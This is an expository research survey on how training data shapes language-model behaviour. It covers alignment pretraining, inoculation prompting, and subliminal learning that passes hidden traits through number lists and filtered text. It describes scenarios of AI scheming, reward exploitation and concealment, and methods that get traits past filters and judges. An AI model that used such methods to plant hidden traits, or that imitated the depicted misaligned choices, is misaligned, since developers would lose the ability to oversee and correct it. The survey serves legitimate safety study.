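A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has described a rule that many people seem to use to predict what a language model such as GPT-3 will do. They assume the model knows certain facts and is capable of certain kinds of reasoning, then ask what the best next-token prediction on the training distribution would be, given that knowledge and those abilities. If a prompt is the first half of a school essay full of spelling mistakes, the rule predicts more mistakes in the second half, because badly spelled essays usually continue that way. Someone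 who thinks of the model as trying to write well would expect correct spelling instead.

The researcher offers this rule only as a way to make a best guess, and thinks a closer look at the training distribution explains many of its apparent errors. For the middle version of the claim, that closer look has to happen before the model answers.

The rule came up in an argument with Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who objects to talk of loss functions "representing" goals. Turner argues that a loss function is a computation that changes the weights during training, which doesn't imply that the trained network wants a low loss, or even that its behavior on new inputs would achieve one. Turner would rather people explain what kind of thinking they hope to produce in a network and why a particular loss function would produce it. The other researcher agreed that this was worth thinking about,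 but wanted to see Turner's approach predict the behavior of existing language models at least as well as the rule does. The two positions are compatible, since the rule doesn't require the model to want anything. The rule's advantage is that it gives a definite answer people can check.

The rule depends on more than the data, though. The loss function defines "best", and the weather model's best prediction changed when the loss function did. What the model learns depends partly on its size and architecture. The rule also has to cover prompts that never occurred in training, for which the objective may not even be defined, as *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* points out. Applying the rule to such a prompt requires judging how it would probably continue if it did occur.

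### Text about AI and the behavior of AI

Developers tell an AI assistant that it is an AI, so a model trained to predict text may behave like the AIs in its training data. Many of those are villains in science fiction or deceptive systems in safety research. Writing about misaligned AI, AI that acts against its developers' intentions, could therefore help cause it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

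Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was pretrained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text (midtraining). The first model learned from the ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI or about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. The other two models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and took the misaligned action for one model and the aligned action for the other.

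The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching synthetic documents. The article questions are therefore close to what the models were trained on, and the textbook questions measure how far the effect spreads beyond that.

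The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns show the same models after post-training, with an instruction describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. "At the end only" means the synthetic documents made up half of an extra billion tokens of training.

| Synthetic documents | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
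|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| None, and most AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned AIs, at the end only | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned AIs, at the end only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Before post-training, the depictions had the predicted effect on the article questions. Misaligned choices rose from a baseline of 45% to 51% with added misaligned depictions, but fell to 31% with filtering and 9% with aligned depictions. On the textbook questions, filtering and aligned depictions had effects of similar size, but adding misaligned depictions throughout training made no difference.

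The increase to 51% is weak evidence by itself, because each question has two options, so random guessing would give 50%, and the ordinary model was already close to that. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence, and so is the 73.5% that misaligned documents produced when they came last.

The 73.5% result came from about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the 50.8% result. A distribution shows how often each example appears but not when, so a forecaster who knew only the overall proportions would have ranked these two models in the wrong order. One could treat the last billion tokens as a separate distribution, as people already do with post-training data, but the forecaster would then need to know the whole sequence of distributions and how much of each one's effect remains after training on the next.

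Each model was trained only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The test also only requires choosing the better of two written options, which is much less demanding than acting well over a long task.

### Bad examples that made a model better

All the models went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterward, the model that had seen documents about misaligned AIs throughout training made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Someone using the rule for predicting models would hardly have expected this. But the model that had seen such documents at the end of training did worse than the ordinary one, making misaligned choices 43% of the time.

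An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, described an experiment that added the misaligned documents only during midtraining. After post-training, that model was still worse than the ordinary one, at 60% against 46% when given no instruction about its role. The draft also reported that a little further training on unrelated questions undid the benefits of post-training, but the team withdrew that finding after a larger test failed to confirm it.

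Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. The idea comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with about a billion weights on mixtures of clean web text and posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan ranged from 0% to 25%, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the model away from it as it writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

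| Method | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without intervention, the model became more toxic as the share of 4chan in its training data grew, as the data would suggest. With any of the interventions, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one trained without it. This benefit shrank once 4chan made up more than about 10% or 15% of the data.

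Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, moving the model 5 units away from toxicity also moves it 4 units along the harmless one. In a toy transformer, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. A model that has read plenty of abuse may likewise have a more separate direction for it, which steering can target with less damage. In the real models, simple classifiers did detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal representations of the 4chan-trained model.

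Steering also makes a model worse at predicting text in general, and the advantage is smaller after accounting for this. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one raised the loss on ordinary web text to about the same level (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean one on the prompts about minority groups (8 against 20), but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

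The parallel with misaligned AI is plausible but incomplete. Li and colleagues mixed toxic text in throughout pretraining, and Tice and colleagues also saw an improvement when they spread the material this way. Neither experiment explains why the same kind of material should help when spread throughout pretraining but do harm at the end. The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* also didn't target deception or power-seeking. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, and the model given aligned documents at the end of pretraining got worse after post-training, going from 1% to 9%.

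Both experiments count against predicting the finished assistant from what the pretraining data shows. They count less strongly against the weaker versions of the claim, because a change of data still changed the outcome.

### Larger models and longer post-training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, partly by reinforcement learning, and left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

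On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On seven conversational tests, the models trained on the two sets of documents mostly performed similarly. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, and the one trained on aligned documents did better on a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

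OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which made good behavior easier to learn. If so, the subject of the documents mattered, not what the AIs in them did. Other kinds of documents may work better. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) cites work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in which documents about the principles an AI should follow improved a model's behavior as an agent, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

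Baines and colleagues' own experiments show how fragile such effects can be. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents describes AIs that follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. Another describes AIs that always pick the cheapest crew. Each model was trained on 190 million tokens from one set, then given 8,192 worked examples in which both policies led to the same choice. In new cases where the policies conflicted, each model usually followed the policy described in its documents. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

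The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite policy. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the cheapest-crew model's rate of picking the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. A reader of the whole corpus, which included millions of words praising the charter, would have expected the charter model to follow it. The documents did have a lasting effect on what that model said about itself in conversation, where it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

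In another experiment, the worked examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. One large model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. In a smaller model, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed AIs applying the two clauses. The documents' effect mostly disappeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, without written reasoning. Most of these results come from one run per setting and a deliberately simple task, but Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity to a few conflicting examples in models of three sizes.

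The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and post-training much more important. The experiments with conflicting examples fit that view. They also fit the view that data determines behavior, since the 164 examples were data too, but they show that the amount of text supporting each behavior is a poor guide to which behavior the model adopts.

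### What "depicts" can mean

The claim that a model behaves as its training data depicts has at least three meanings. It can refer to how often a behavior occurs in the data, whether the text approves of the behavior, or whose behavior it is. None of these covers subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

Frequency has the most direct connection to training, since cross-entropy rewards a model for matching it. As frequency would predict, toxicity before any intervention rose with the share of 4chan data, up to 20%. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar result for statements about behavior. Models exploited flaws in how they are scored more after training on documents saying that language models often do this, and less after training on documents saying the opposite. But frequency alone can't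 explain the results for documents about aligned AIs. Many of these documents describe an AI considering a misaligned action, explain the action's appeal, and have the AI reject it. Although they mention misaligned actions constantly, training on them produced the lowest rates of misaligned choices.

The documents that approve of the aligned choice also show the AI making it, so it is unclear whether the model absorbed the approval or only the behavior. The misaligned documents come closer to separating the two. OpenAI reproduces one, a mock news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw, which goes on to discuss what this means for safer design. Most readers would call it a warning, but to someone predicting what an AI will do next, it is evidence that AIs keep quiet, whatever its author thinks of that. No experiment described here varied the author's verdict while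 keeping the AI's behavior the same, so how much approval matters remains unknown. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues in which models learned poorly from documents containing negations, which gives some reason to doubt that models reliably take in disapproval.

The third meaning, which concerns whose behavior the data depicts, has better support. Web text depicts millions of people and characters, and no model could behave like all of them at once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. It holds that a network learns many personas in pretraining, and that post-training brings out one of them and refines it as the assistant. On this view, 4chan posts teach the network what a 4chan user would write, but whether the assistant writes that way depends on which persona post-training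 selects.

Tice and colleagues tried to build such a persona from scratch. They added about 29,000 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a token found nowhere else in the data, and then told the model that it was this being. It made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, but it had also been trained on filtered text, which lowers the rate by itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stories. Documents about specific high-stakes choices worked much better than either the stories or classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI. Much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and a good deed in an everyday setting may teach a small model little about whether to resist being shut down.

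The clearest evidence that context matters comes from inoculation prompting. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training on the same kind of insecure code, but with an instruction before each example telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without that instruction, the trained model very rarely misbehaved. The training outputs were the same in both cases, so the added instruction changed what the model learned from them.

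A likely explanation is that the instruction makes the bad output more probable before training. Suppose a model assigns insecure code a probability of 1% under ordinary instructions and 60% when told to be malicious. The cross-entropy loss on an insecure answer is 4.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The model therefore needs to change much less in the second case, and most of that change can be specific to malicious assistants.

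The model had still learned the misbehavior. Telling it that it was evil easily brought the misbehavior back. Telling it that it wrote insecure code did so to some degree, and so did telling it that it wrote secure code, which a reader of the training examples would not have expected. Anyone checking a dataset for harmful content therefore has to read the instructions as well as the answers, and even then can't be sure which later instructions will trigger misbehavior.

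### Whether the data sets an upper limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that a model that behaves as its data depicts could still become more capable than the people whose work it learned from. He gave the example of someone shut in a box who has to predict the next word of everything on the internet. In his view, getting better at this task would keep requiring more intelligence, even beyond that of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

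For example, a textbook author might multiply the primes 37 and 41 and write that the prime factors of 1,517 are 37 and 41. A predictor that has seen the sentence only up to "are" has to factor 1,517, which is harder than multiplying the primes, and far harder when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Similarly, a predictor of news reports has to foresee events that the reporter only had to record.

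The argument concerns what the lowest possible loss would require, and training may not get anywhere near that loss. One respondent accepts that the task has no upper limit but asks whether the model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. The loss function alone doesn't answer this. One could compare a model's direct forecasts of how a news story will turn out with the forecasts it reaches by writing out, step by step, how a person would reason about the story. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning, and that ability depends more closely on what the data shows.

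In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a more modest way past the apparent limit. They trained small transformers, with 50 million weights, to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The training data included no ratings, pictures of the board or explanation of the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Playing against a standard chess program, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training games, but the third did not exceed 1500.

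The models surpassed the players they were trained on only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favor its most likely outputs. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at a temperature near zero the model almost always picks the most likely move.

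Suppose three players each face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one.

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Model's probability for the good move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | blunder | 2/3 |
| 2 | good | blunder | good | 2/3 |
| 3 | blunder | good | good | 2/3 |

Suppose a model is trained on the moves of three players, and in each position two of them play the good move and one blunders, so that each player finds the good move two times in three. A model that matches this data perfectly does the same when sampled at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and the model plays the good move 80% of the time. Near zero it plays the good move every time, because that is always the most common move in the data. If two of the players had made the same mistake in one position, however, a low temperature would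 have made the model repeat that mistake more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the low temperature is necessary in their setting. If each of $k$ players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, the ideal model $\hat f$ is the average of the players $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and so is its expected reward $R$:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

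Plain imitation averages over the players, so it can't beat the best one. The proof doesn't cover cases where better players supplied a larger share of the moves in some positions than in others.

The experiments fit this explanation. For the model trained only on 1000-rated games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders. The games of players rated up to 1500 also contained less varied moves than the games of weaker players. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model did not outperform the players it was trained on, who may share their remaining mistakes. They point out that averaging away errors gives no reason to expect a model to produce ideas that no human expert could have had.

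Someone who read the 1000-rated games and expected a 1000-rated player would have been wrong by about 500 points, so this result counts against predicting a model's behavior from the content of its training data. The middle version of the claim does better. For common openings, anyone with the game records could count the moves and find the majority choice before training. After about 16 moves, almost every position is unique, so counting no longer helps, and the model's play depends on generalizing across different positions that call for similar moves. The forecaster would also need to know the temperature, which people choose after training and which determines whether the same weights play above or below the level of the best players in the training data.

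## Effects of training data that reading it does not reveal

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behavior from data in which a reader finds nothing related to that behavior. Someone reading the chess records, by contrast, could at least see the moves that shaped the model's play. Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their study in 2026.

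### A preference passed on through numbers

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same language model, a teacher and a student.

1. Researchers give the teacher a preference, for example with an instruction saying that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers. A list that starts 192, 437, 362 might get the continuation 654, 823, 571.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
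4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining prompts and answers. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal, in dozens of different wordings.

The student names owls much more often than before training. It may also mention owls when answering everyday questions unrelated to animals.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, and *Subliminal Learning Across Models* mentions a version that passed on misaligned behavior.

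Cloud and colleagues also searched the data for the hidden trait. They asked another language model to judge the examples, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait by reading them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that neither method found it.

### Why shared weights could carry a trait

In these first experiments, the preference did not pass between models that started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues had a theoretical argument for why shared starting weights would matter, and the argument is short for squared error.

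Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that the teacher and student both have before any fine-tuning. Suppose that learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights slightly, to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On a prompt $x$ about numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step that moves the student's output toward the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of this change that lies along the teacher's own change is proportional to

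$$\Delta^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta = \|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If $\Delta$ was the direction in which the preference for owls grows fastest, the student's preference for owls will usually grow too.

A toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its liking for owls is $a+b$, and its answer to a number prompt is $2a+b$. Training the teacher to like owls adds 0.1 to both weights, which raises its answer to the number prompt by 0.3. The student is trained only to reduce this difference of 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, one training step adds 0.06 to $a$ and 0.03 to $b$, so the student's liking for owls rises by 0.09. In a different model whose liking for owls is $a-3b$, the same step would lower it by 0.03.

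The argument shows that shared weights are enough for some transfer in an idealized case with one very small step, but not that they are necessary or that the effect will be large after hundreds of steps on sampled numbers.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which costs much less than changing every weight. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

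$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices, the rank $r$ is the length of their short side, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million.

Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 examples at many LoRA ranks. As the rank increased, transfer rose and then fell. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer, and the researchers concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

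The effect also depended on text that most readers would skip. Qwen's default instruction, which names the model and its maker, accompanied every training example. At rank 32, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher chose wolves 50% of the time with this instruction present and 13% without it, compared with a baseline of 9%. Another student, trained at rank 8 with an instruction that named ChatGPT instead, chose wolves 98% of the time under that instruction and 1% under Qwen's.

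Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed the conclusion about LoRA in November. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Low ranks need larger steps, so low-rank students barely learned anything at the shared rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 examples, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning.

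These results are close to best cases, because Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherent text. They still show that the effect doesn't require LoRA, and they confirm that, at the usual scale of 10,000 examples, whether the student acquires the trait depends heavily on how it was fine-tuned.

Feng and colleagues propose that regularization, meaning anything that limits how freely training can change a model, strengthens transfer. A low rank is one such limit, and a penalty on large weight changes is another. With that penalty, a rank-256 student acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student without it. More examples have a similar effect. A student can memorize 10,000 lists of numbers, but each new list makes memorizing harder, while a preference for cats slightly improves its predictions for all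 of them. Repeating the same examples doesn't have this effect. In high-rank students, 40 passes over 10,000 examples produced weaker transfer than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

The numbers come from the same distribution no matter how many the student sees, but the size of the sample can still change what a model learns, as in the Bayesian inequality about simple and complex solutions.

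### Transfer between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which include versions that differ in initial weights, data order or pretraining corpus. "Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining, whereas the theoretical argument concerns the weights at the start of fine-tuning.

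Each teacher learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, then wrote 10,000 lists of numbers to train the students. The test measured the probability each student gave the teacher's animal in new sentences of this kind, and compared it with the probability given by control students, which were trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

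| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
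| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore occurs between models with different initial weights, corpora, sizes and architectures. In the fourth row, 5,010 students exceeded every control, and more than 586 would rarely have done so by chance. But the effect is far weaker than within a single model, and the medians include only the students that exceeded the controls.

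Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that made the students worse at predicting text in general, whereas the OLMo students got hardly any worse.

All the students in the table were trained with LoRA. Tang and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning on students that shared the teacher's starting model. The preference passed to these students with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with AdamW. The study supports Feng and colleagues on LoRA, but it does not show full fine-tuning passing a preference between different models.

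In Pythia, shared initial weights mattered more for transfer than shared data order. In OLMo, a shared corpus mattered slightly more than shared initial weights, perhaps because models trained on the same text learn some of the same associations. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with the same initial weights, data and software version, but on different hardware. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders, evidently because small numerical differences had built up over 143,000 training steps.

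The effect also depends on how far pretraining has progressed. Teachers made from early checkpoints learned their preference almost perfectly, but students from the same checkpoint picked it up only weakly from the teachers' numbers. Later checkpoints generally made better teachers and better students, though the two did not always improve together. Numbers from the Pythia-160M checkpoint at 85,000 steps had more effect on later checkpoints than on that checkpoint itself. Tang and colleagues modeled the result for each pairing of checkpoints as a teacher factor times a student factor, plus a correction for how close the checkpoints were. This model accounted for about 95% to 98% of the variation.

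### What the numbers carry

The preference could be in the order of the numbers, in how they relate to the prompt, or in which numbers the teacher writes most often. To separate these possibilities, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers. They took lists written by a model with no added preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new lists had the teacher's frequencies but no connection between one number and the next, or between the numbers and the prompt.

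Across four animals and three Pythia models, students trained on these artificial lists gained 40% to 92% as much as students trained on the teacher's lists. For dogs in Pythia-160M, the average probability was 0.730 with the teacher's lists, 0.459 with the artificial lists and 0.011 in the controls. After subtracting the control value, the artificial lists retained 0.448 of the 0.719 gain, or 62%. In four OLMo models taught to prefer elephants, they retained only 5% to 36%.

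Transfer also depended on which numbers were common. In six comparisons, the researchers randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits. Transfer fell in all six, and in five it fell almost to the level of the controls.

The Pythia percentages need some care because those teachers usually wrote one number per answer, while the artificial lists contained about ten. When Tang and colleagues cut the artificial lists to one number each, the 62% for dogs fell to 29%. Earlier studies of larger models that had already learned to follow instructions found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers removed most of the effect. Number frequencies may therefore carry much of the preference in some models, and longer patterns in others.

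The link between a model's love of dogs and the numbers it writes more often could come from associations in text or from accidental connections in the model's weights. An association in text might make a model that loves cats write more nines, for example, because cats are supposed to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested these explanations by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should drown out meaningful associations but add accidental ones. Subliminal learning became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, which favors the accidental explanation. Accidental connections particular to one model can't fully explain the effect, though, because some of the preference passes between models with different initial weights and training corpora.

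The student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on each teacher's output changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. A teacher whose favorite color was emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than its probability of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own.

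Ordinary text can have this property too, not only number lists. In phantom transfer, a method Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, the teacher favors something, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary requests. A filter and a language-model judge told what to look for remove every answer that seems to show the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even when they come from a different model family from the teacher. Later work found that these answers contained faint traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify, so whether a trait is visible depends partly on how closely someone looks.

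Logit-linear selection, from a 2026 study by Aden-Ali and colleagues, does not need a teacher to write anything. It starts from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, such as those from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and scores each pair by

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $p$ the prompt, $s$ an instruction to love owls, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the score is $\log 3 - \log 2$, or about 0.41. The researchers keep only the highest-scoring pairs. Feng and colleagues confirmed that students trained on such pairs can acquire the love of owls. Nobody wrote or changed any text to produce this effect. The selection changed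 only how often each kind of pair appeared.

### Information in the distribution but not in the depicted content

These experiments count against the strong version of the claim. A reader would see only lists of random numbers from both a teacher that loves owls and one with no preference, but models trained on the two datasets behave differently. The lists do not depict owls in any of the three senses, since they do not mention owls, approve of them or show anyone choosing them.

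Researchers created these datasets deliberately, and a favorite animal hardly matters. The results are therefore limited evidence about everyday training, where nobody has measured how often hidden traits pass on. Even so, harmless content does not guarantee a harmless model. Language models now write, filter and label a good deal of training data, so a developer could unintentionally create conditions in which hidden traits pass on.

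The middle version is partly right. The two datasets have different distributions, and in Pythia a simple count of the numbers reveals much of the difference. But a forecaster who noticed that a few numbers were unusually common wouldn't know what to expect without also knowing that, in this particular student, those numbers are associated with dogs.

The effect of the data therefore depends on which model trains on it. The same lists that give one Pythia model a strong preference may barely affect another. A defender of the middle version can answer that the starting model is a product of earlier data, so the data from both stages together would determine the result. That explains some of the differences in the table, such as the effect of changing the corpus, but not the effect of different initial weights or the weak transfer between Pythia-160M and its retrained copy, since the pretraining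 data was the same in both cases.

Someone who reads only the training text can also miss a preference that is fairly plain in the labels. In a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote the training text and the teacher labelled it with a probability for every possible next token. Filters kept animals out of the text, leaving almost no sign of the teacher's preference, but a preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In the labels, the teacher placed words related to its animal among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing animal names from the loss greatly weakened the transfer.

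### Reading data with a model's help

If people cannot tell from reading a dataset what a model will learn from it, they may be able to find out by using a model to examine the data. There are several ways to do this, with different requirements.

**Datamodels**, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, treat training as a black box. The researchers trained very many image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset, recorded each classifier's output on a chosen test picture, and fitted a linear formula to the results:

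$$\hat f(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Here $S$ is the subset, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. Suppose the output is the model's score for "ship" minus its score for the next most likely class, and $b$ is 0.5. If a subset includes two similar ships with weights of 0.3 each and a misleading airplane with a weight of −0.4, the formula predicts 0.7. Ilyas and colleagues found that such formulas could predict the outputs of newly trained classifiers well.

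A datamodel could in principle show that certain lists of numbers increase a model's preference for owls, because the method doesn't depend on whether an example looks relevant. But it requires many training runs and covers only examples from the original collection. Someone also has to choose the output to predict, and few people with a dataset of numbers would think to ask about owls. Ilyas and colleagues' study appeared three years before the first work on subliminal learning, so it did not test data of this kind.

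**Persona vectors**, from a 2025 study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, need no trial runs but do need access to a model's internal activity. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers have the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. The vector $v$ is the difference between the average activity in the two cases. They then measure how far the answers in a training set lie along this direction, compared with the answers the model would have given by itself:

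$$\text{shift} = \overline{h_{\text{data}}\cdot v} - \overline{h_{\text{own}}\cdot v}$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity for an answer and the bar means an average. If the training answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1.2, the shift is 1.8, and the forecast is that training will make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found that this shift tracked how much a trait grew during fine-tuning. The method works one trait at a time, so it can't give warning of a trait that nobody thought to name.

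Hadley and Gultepe came closest to testing this approach on data with no visible trait. They made a vector for each animal from the model's activity when it was asked to talk about that animal, and used these vectors to create some of their teachers. They then fed the numbers these teachers generated to the original model, before any fine-tuning. The model's activity showed no correlation with the teacher's vector, so a method that reads activity in this way would have missed the trait. The gradients did show a correlation, and they record how training on the data would change the model, which is more relevant here than how the model represents the data when reading it.

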